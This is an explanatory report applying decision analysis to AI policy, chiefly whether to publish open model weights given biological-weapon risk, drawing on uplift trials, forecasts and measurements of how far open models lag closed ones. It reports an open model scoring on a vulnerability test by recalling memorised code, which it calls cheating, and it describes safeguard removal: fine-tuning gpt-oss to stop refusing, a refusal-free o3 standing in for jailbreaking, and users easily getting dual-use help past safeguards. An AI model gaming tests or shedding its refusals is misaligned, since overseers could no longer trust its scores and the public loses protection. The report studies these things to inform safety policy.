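# The uncertainties that decide AI policy choices on open weights, compute thresholds, chip exports and releases

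## What makes an uncertainty decide a policy choice

AI policy covers the choices that governments and AI companies make about who may build advanced AI systems, who may use them and on what conditions. These choices include whether a developer should publish a model for anyone to download, how large a training run must be before legal duties apply to it, and whether to sell advanced chips to China, let foreigners use American models, require government approval before a release, or delay the training of more capable systems. People have to make these choices without knowing several of the relevant facts. A given choice may not depend on the best-known disputes, which are about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how soon human-level AI will arrive. Decision analysis, a field that took shape in the 1960s, offers a way to check whether it does. The analyst works out what each option would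 lead to under each plausible answer to a question, and sees whether the best option changes.

### Models, weights and compute

Today's AI models are essentially very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

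People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the software pipeline that produced the weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework together. It stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and users can remove its safeguards with some further training.

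Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI, cites a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean that describes the technique. Distillation matters for policy because the weaker model's developer needs only the stronger model's answers, which customers get when a company sells access to its model.

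Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same review. Inference compute is the arithmetic a trained model uses while answering. It grows when the user lets the model reason for longer, so two people can get quite different performance from the same weights.

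Marginal uplift is the ability a model adds to what a person could already do with everything else available, including search engines, textbooks and other models. A model that gives detailed help with something dangerous can still have a marginal uplift near zero if a quick search would turn up the same help.

### Break-even values

In decision analysis, a decision is a choice that a particular decision-maker has to make. An option is a course of action open to them, including leaving things as they are. Each option has a score, which measures how good its results would be by the decision-maker's own standards. The score usually depends on facts the decision-maker does not know.

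The break-even value of an uncertain quantity is the value at which two options are equally good. One option is better above that value, and the other is better below it. A hinge uncertainty is an open question whose plausible answers would lead the same decision-maker to different choices. The definition specifies the same decision-maker because two officials who agree on every fact may still choose differently if one cares more about economic growth and the other about rare disasters. Experiments can't settle that kind of disagreement because it is about values.

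American regulators have used break-even reasoning for decades. When an agency cannot estimate a rule's benefits, it can still ask how large they would have to be to justify the costs. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends this method, which it calls "threshold analysis", in the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The office later issued a revised edition but rescinded it in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) urges agencies to use threshold analysis when they cannot produce an overall estimate, rather than giving exact figures for some effects and vague descriptions of the rest.

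The method is appealing because it requires less knowledge. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014), a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the easy case. If the agency can put lower and upper bounds on the benefits, and both are above the costs or both are below, it knows what to do without knowing their exact size.

### What an answer is worth

Break-even values show whether a question could change a choice. Decision analysts also have a measure of how much the answer would be worth. Write *a* for an option, θ for the unknown facts, U(a, θ) for the score of option *a* when the facts are θ, and E for the average over all the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

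**Value of perfect information = E[max over a of U(a, θ)] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]**

In the second term, the decision-maker chooses without knowing the facts, so they average each option's score over everything that might be true and take the option with the best average. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best option for them. We average the resulting scores over everything that might be true, because nobody knows in advance what the facts are. The first term minus the second is the value of learning the facts before choosing. It is never negative, since a decision-maker who learns something useless can ignore it, and it is zero when the same option is best whatever the facts are.

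The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to observe an uncertain fact before choosing. For this plain definition, *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) cites Ronald Howard's work of 1966 and a later book by Howard Raiffa. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) with first setting out the concept in detail. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recounts that Schlaifer read the standard works after taking over statistics teaching at Harvard Business School, and concluded that they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from the decisions it was meant to serve. Howard, at Stanford, arrived at the name "decision analysis" independently.

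The formula also works for one unknown at a time. The analyst assumes that the decision-maker will learn one quantity exactly and nothing more about the others, then calculates how much the choice improves on average. Conservation scientists use such calculations to choose research topics. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* explains that, in this setting, an uncertainty "matters" to the extent that resolving it improves the results of people's later actions.

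*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* is a British evaluation of U@Uni, an online health programme for new university students. It put the value of resolving every uncertainty about developing and running the programme at £39 a person, or £18.3 million across one year's intake of new students. Most of the doubt was about the programme's effect on physical activity and the chance that non-smokers would take up smoking without the programme. When the decision was only about roll-out, the value fell to £1.71 a person. The programme was the same in both calculations, but the value of resolving an uncertainty depends on the decision it informs.

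### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented, and so are the units. A developer has trained a model and can either publish the weights or withhold them. Publishing brings a benefit of 10. It also adds a probability *q* of a disaster that costs 10,000. Withholding would prevent only a share *s* of that expected loss, because somebody else may publish a similar model soon afterwards. The rest of the loss falls on both options alike and drops out of the comparison. If withholding scores 0, then:

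**Score of publishing = 10 − q × s × 10,000**

Suppose first that *s* is 0.5. The break-even value of *q*, at which publishing and withholding are equally good, is then 0.002. Half of the developer's experts put *q* at 0.0005 and half put it at 0.005, and the developer thinks each group is equally likely to be right. Publishing scores 7.5 if *q* is the lower value and −15 if it is the higher one. The average is −3.75, so a developer who doesn't know which is right does best to withhold and score 0. A developer who could learn *q* beforehand would publish at the lower value and withhold at the higher one, scoring 7.5 half the time and 0 the other half. That averages 3.75, compared with 0 for withholding every time, so learning *q* is worth 3.75.

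Now suppose *s* is 0.05, perhaps because a rival is about to publish something just as capable. The break-even value of *q* rises to 0.02, four times the pessimists' figure, so publishing is the better choice whichever estimate of *q* is right. Learning *q* is therefore worth nothing, even though the experts disagree as much as before.

| Score of publishing | s = 0.5 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.0005 | 7.5 | 9.75 |
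| q = 0.005 | −15 | 7.5 |

The answer to one question can therefore make another irrelevant, which affects what to study. If the developer knows neither quantity and thinks all four cells of the table are equally likely, publishing without studying either scores about 2.4 on average, which beats withholding. Learning *s* alone would raise that average by about 1.9. It would also show whether to study *q*, because learning *q* would add another 3.75 on average if *s* is 0.5 and nothing if *s* is 0.05. Likewise, a developer who first learns that *q* is 0.0005 can publish without studying *s*.

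Jackson and colleagues treat the formula's figure as a ceiling on the value of any study, because the formula assumes perfect information and real studies are less reliable. In the earlier case where *s* is 0.5, a study of *q* might give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever camp is right. After a reassuring result, publishing scores 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 15, which is 3. After an alarming result, the developer withholds. Reassuring results turn up half the time, so the study is worth 1.5, well under half the value of certainty. If the study is right only two-thirds of the time, its value falls to zero, because even a reassuring result would no longer justify publishing. A question can therefore be a hinge uncertainty even when the available research on it is too weak to change anyone's decision.

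### Disputes that leave the choice alone

Even a heated dispute about something important may make no difference to a particular decision. This commonly happens in three ways.

**The whole range of estimates lies on one side of the break-even value.** In this case, even a wide disagreement doesn't change the choice. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites two groups whose estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference. If a precaution were worth taking at any probability above 0.0001, both groups should take it.

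But the test requires the whole plausible range, and people are bad at estimating it. Farber objects that agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to make a single estimate, so it may be optimistic to trust their upper and lower bounds. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Raiffa and his colleagues asked engineers and marketing specialists for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

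An unlikely value at the end of a range can also decide the choice. Suppose the invented developer again has *s* at 0.5, with a 90% chance that *q* is 0.0005 and a 10% chance that it is 0.05. Then *q* is very likely below break-even, but publishing scores −17.25 on average, so the developer should withhold. Showing that a value is probably on the safe side of break-even is therefore not enough to dismiss a dispute about it. Anyone who wants to dismiss one on those grounds should first widen the range and check whether the conclusion still holds.

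People who reasonably refuse to put odds on something they know so little about can often still use the test. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A bet that needs a chance above 0.7 is bad whatever the hidden faces show, and a bet that needs only 0.1 is good. If the bet needs 0.5, the hidden faces decide whether it is good, so it is worth turning the die over to see them. Expert opinion on AI is messier than a die, and Lohn warns that when experts contradict each other, the combined figures for what the evidence supports and what it leaves open may no longer be reliable limits on the probability.

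**The policy does not affect the disputed quantity.** Suppose people disagree about whether existing open-weight models will do 100 or 100,000 units of damage over the next decade. If publishing one more model would not change that damage, the developer subtracts the same amount from both options, and the difference between them stays the same. In the notation above, U(a, θ) = V(a) + W(θ), where V depends only on the option and W depends only on the facts. Both terms of the formula are then equal, so the value of information is zero however large W is.

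The hard part is showing that the quantity is separate. If existing models already give would-be attackers all the help they can use, the new model's marginal uplift is small and *q* falls, so the argument about existing models still affects the choice through *q*.

**The answer will come too late.** Policymakers may have to decide before the research is finished. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on tests for toxic chemicals, treats the value of getting perfect information immediately as a separate case and weighs what a test would reveal against the time and money it takes.

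In the invented example with *s* at 0.5, suppose the developer withholds the model while researchers measure *q*, and the delay uses up 4 of the 10 units of benefit. If *q* turns out to be low, publishing late scores 3.5 instead of 7.5, and the research is worth 1.75 instead of 3.75. If the delay uses up 7.5 units, the research is worth nothing. Had the developer published the model straight away, even an early answer would have been useless, because nobody can recall the weights.

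## Open-weight release and the risk of biological weapons

A leading argument against letting developers publish a capable model's weights is that somebody might use the model to make a biological weapon. In the invented example above, the choice depended on *q*, how much publishing adds to the probability of disaster. Nobody can measure *q* directly for an epidemic, but researchers have measured one part of it by giving some beginners an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do on biology tasks.

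### From a model to an epidemic

An attacker has to want to cause an epidemic, learn what that would take, plan it, do the laboratory work and then use the result. A model could help with the knowledge and the planning, which mostly involve text. It could also help in the laboratory by suggesting why an experiment failed, but a person would still have to obtain the materials and handle the equipment.

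Because an attacker has to get through every stage, help matters most at the stage where people usually fail. In an invented example, half of would-be attackers can plan competently and 2% of those can do the laboratory work, so 1% get through both stages. A model that made everyone's plan competent would raise that 1% to 2%, while a model that raised the laboratory success rate from 2% to 20% would raise it to 10%.

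*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses a simple model to turn test results into estimates of risk, drawing on historical cases and expert judgement. It considers a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them draw up worrying attack plans. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or a cost of about $100 billion.

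Closed models come with some protection that releasing the weights weakens, because anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. For *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models at RAND, an American research institute. Some of their questions involved high-risk organisms or dual-use tasks, work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Refusals and content filters largely kept the leading closed-weight models from engaging with those questions.

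Safeguards on closed models don't reliably keep users from getting dual-use information. In an experiment with mid-2025 models, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting it despite the safeguards. Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities from an attacker only to the extent that the developer's safeguards work, and if they fail most of the time, the attacker can get much the same help from the closed model.

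### Beginners in the laboratory

For years there was only thin evidence on how much AI models help people make biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, called the existing studies nascent and often speculative. Developers relied mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and models soon began to outscore experts on them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have quickly reached top scores on the published benchmarks, including those meant to measure practical laboratory skill. The tests leave out many real-world difficulties, so it is hard to tell how much danger the high scores indicate.

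*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

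The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals and no training except in safety and using AI. Together, their tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

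That result is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could easily have missed a modest benefit, though a large one is much harder to reconcile with the results. A standard 95% interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. In a METR post, one of the trial's senior authors gives a 15-point gain as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and that is well outside the interval.

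The intermediate steps do suggest some benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the fact, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

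A tiny pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory points the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe asking ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time, given four successes among ten people. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so neither figure shows what beginners can do unaided. The researchers treat the study mainly as practice for running better ones.

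The UK government's AI Security Institute has been more emphatic. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news report on the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute also reports that beginners with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. But the news report gives no comparable figure for carrying out such a plan, the stage at which most of the participants in Massachusetts failed.

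All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Large gains on a computer, small ones at the bench

Zhang and colleagues tested much the same generation of models and got a very different result. They gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks either with AI or without. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which somewhat favored the beginners.

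The obvious explanation for the gap between the two trials is that answering a question about an experiment is different from doing it. Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because somebody learning a manual skill would rather watch it being done than read about it.

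Another part of the explanation is that beginners are bad at using models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the people using them, so the people must have been ignoring good answers or asking poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have examined pictures of their failed experiments. Beginners also have trouble spotting wrong answers, and may spend a week on a bad suggestion that an expert could reject.

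The models also gave many wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examined whether participants chose the right components before building anything, a step they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this right. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with components and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

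Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad AI advice caused a good share of the failures, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Better models would change little if poor manual skill had caused nearly all the failures. However, the analysis covers only the AI group, and people with the internet alone failed at much the same rate. It shows that the AI advice could be improved, but not how much of that improvement the newer models have made.

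### Newer models, trained scientists and practical skill

The most serious problem with using the trial today is that its models are old. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running and have released many more since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

People who think the result will hold up can point to forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for the Forecasting Research Institute. After seeing the trial's result, the respondents expected 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

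Those forecasts deserve limited trust, because before the result came out the same people predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%. Most members of an earlier panel thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve at biology and overestimated how much that helps a beginner in the lab, and it is unclear which mistake they are making now.

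The trial also studied beginners, who may be the wrong people to worry about. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Trained people can judge a model's advice and already have the manual skills, so the obstacles that held back the beginners would hinder them less. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies of expert teams to begin now, but acknowledges that they will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

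Even a model that experts find very useful may add little to what they can do, because they can already do a good deal without AI. There are also far fewer experts, and the argument for restricting models rests largely on the worry that AI will widen the pool of capable people. The trial's participants are a fair match for that wider pool. About four-fifths came from science, technology or mathematics, and half from biological fields, so their backgrounds were similar to those of the graduates in GovAI's estimate. These points do not rule out a large effect on a small group of skilled people, and no laboratory trial has tested for one.

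Some researchers think practical skill was never much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that each gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier give false reassurance. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, make a similar case from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills.

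The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. But Brent and McKelvey graded what the models wrote. When Hong and colleagues graded what people made, about 94% of those people fell short, even though they had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and keep the work secret.

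Even if Brent and McKelvey are right that a lack of practical skill stops hardly anybody, whether publishing weights is more dangerous depends on what else has prevented attacks so far. If the barrier is missing knowledge, a model can supply it, and open weights become a bigger risk. If it is that few capable people want to cause an epidemic, a model changes much less.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

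In August 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. Developers usually test a model as it will be released, including its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) thought this was a mistake for an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they tried to do what a capable attacker would do. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch.

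First they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it on biology and on using a web browser, and tested its biological knowledge and troubleshooting. They compared it with four models that were already available. Three were Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fourth was o3, a closed model, in a version without refusals that stood in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model (tricking it past its safeguards).

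The modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it scored a single point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. In SecureBio's separate tests, the modified version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and OpenAI released it.

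"Marginal" here meant relative to other models that people could already use. That is the right comparison for a single release, since an attacker who can't download gpt-oss will download something else. The comparison may even have overstated the difference, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the Chinese models the same kind of extra training.

When every developer applies the same test, small increases can add up. A new model can pass if it is only slightly better than the best open model, but each release raises that baseline. Ten releases that each add 4 points add 40 in total, without anyone deciding that 40 points is acceptable. A government setting a rule for all developers would therefore also want a fixed baseline, such as what beginners can do with the internet alone. The laboratory trial used that baseline, and it covers a model about as good as gpt-oss because o3 was one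 of the models its participants could use.

### Epidemic forecasts and DNA screening

Before the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It also asked how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, and if governments and companies took precautions. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median answers.

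| Situation | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaking and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Later forecasts do not support 1.5% as the current estimate, even though AI has already reached the level in the second row. Parry and colleagues asked their panel a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and the median answer was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% when the panel learned the result of the laboratory trial. The two panels had different members, but experts seem to have found the benchmark less alarming once a model had passed it than they had expected to.

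The last row is more useful for the choice about weights. In DNA screening, companies that make synthetic DNA to order check the customer's identity and whether the sequence is dangerous. Screening applies when an attacker tries to get materials, regardless of whether their advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* suggests that strict screening may do more than regulating AI.

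By the experts' figures, the precautions together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds. The institute's summary gives only their combined effect, so it is unknown how much each one contributes, and the choice depends on that. If screening alone would cut the risk to 0.5%, keeping weights closed and blocking jailbreaks would remove only another 0.1 points. If screening alone would cut it only to 1.1%, those two measures would remove another 0.7 points. GovAI's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of the kind it considers. With that death toll, the two AI measures would save about 1,400 expected lives a year in the first case and nearly 10,000 in the second.

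A single developer keeping its weights closed would save fewer lives, because the experts assumed that every frontier model would have closed weights. Good screening lowers *q* in the earlier example because it stops some attackers whatever model they use.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current methods of screening DNA orders, which check them against lists, as uneven. Harvard's Belfer Center wants the United States to make screening universal, including for private-sector orders, and to require companies to verify their customers. A government that did this could be more relaxed about open weights. Until a government does this, it can't treat screening as a replacement for other precautions. Even universal screening would miss an attacker who never needed to order DNA.

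Biosecurity experts mostly want both safeguards on models and other layers of defence. Participants in a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured combining model safeguards with screening, monitoring and preparation for outbreaks. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building such layers before anyone has shown that AI-enabled weapons work. For screening, this advice is sound whatever the next trial finds, because screening also protects against attackers who don't use AI and restricts researchers little. The case for restricting weights depends much more on how large the uplift is, because restriction takes useful models away from everyone who would have downloaded them.

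### A trial result that would reverse the choice

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks. The median forecast for the annual chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. When the panel imagined 50% of participants succeeding, it rose to 1.3%.

By GovAI's figures, the rise of 0.4 points would add about 5,600 expected deaths a year, a cost of $47 billion. If withholding one model would prevent a tenth of that, publishing it would have to bring benefits worth roughly $5 billion a year to break even. Few single releases could plausibly bring that much when other open models can do most of the same work. With the uplift found in the 2025 trial, the same calculation gives a cost near zero, so publishing is clearly the better choice.

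A repeat with the same number of people, about 76 in each group, would detect a difference between 5% and 25% roughly nine times in ten. It would probably miss a difference between 5% and the 11% that the panel expects by 2030. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that smaller difference.

Two changes to the trial design would help with decisions about releasing weights. First, a trial of an open-weight model has to finish before publication. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and tightening a closed model's safeguards if the results are bad, but acknowledges that this fails for a release nobody can undo. Second, the trial could include a third group that uses the best model people can already download. Comparing AI with the internet measures how much a model helps in total, but the developer needs to know how much one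 more model adds. The third group should add little to the cost, because most of the first trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed and, according to METR's post, adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there.

Suppose 25% of the people using the new model finished, while the internet group and the group with the existing open model both stayed near 5%. A developer or government that had been willing to allow publication should then withhold the weights, at least until DNA screening was good enough to offset the added risk. If 25% also finished with the existing open model, the danger would be just as great, but withholding the new model would barely reduce it, so the effort should go into screening.

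## How long withholding weights keeps a model's abilities scarce

A developer who withholds a dangerous model keeps its abilities scarce only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. In the earlier invented example, *s* was the share of the expected loss that withholding would prevent, and the developer's best choice changed when *s* fell from 0.5 to 0.05. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of *s*. If a model would do harm at a steady rate for five years, and an equally capable one will be free to download in three months, withholding prevents three months of harm out of sixty, so *s* is 0.05.

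### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's test score and find the first closed model that did at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

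Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so careful estimates for the same model can be two months or three, depending on when they are made.

The method also measures only past gaps, while a developer deciding whether to publish its newest model's weights needs to know how long that model will go unmatched. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models had made that spring.

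One of those two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (working methods of breaking into a system through a software flaw) without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the same about five months later.

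### Why the estimates differ

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on what is tested. In hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Their research group, Epoch AI, finds an average lag of only four months on its general index since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse pattern for an earlier model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In general ability, GLM-5.2 was level with a model from six months before, and in hacking with one from four months before.

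| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January, general ability | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
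| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

The measured gap also depends on the test. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. A test can't show much of a gap when every good model gets nearly full marks, and developers may have trained on the answers to a public test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical mistakes can make the models look worse than they are.

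A model can also score well by recalling code it has memorised. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter or longer.

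The lag also shows no dependable trend. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through past lags and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. The lag in hacking ability did narrow, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to AISI's figure of four to seven months. It has stayed roughly the same since, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that Kimi, whose weights were published in November, was about level with a closed model from June. Three to seven months is a reasonable working range for the lag.

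All these figures measure the time between one public release and another. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before release. Companies can also give chosen defenders early access.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used it that way in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that more than 10,000 flaws were found in important software. But each flaw remains dangerous until the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it.

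Maintainers have more and more flaws to fix. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in recorded flaws that will take a long time to level off, and cites a news report that security incident responders are strained. Attackers exploit only a small minority of recorded flaws.

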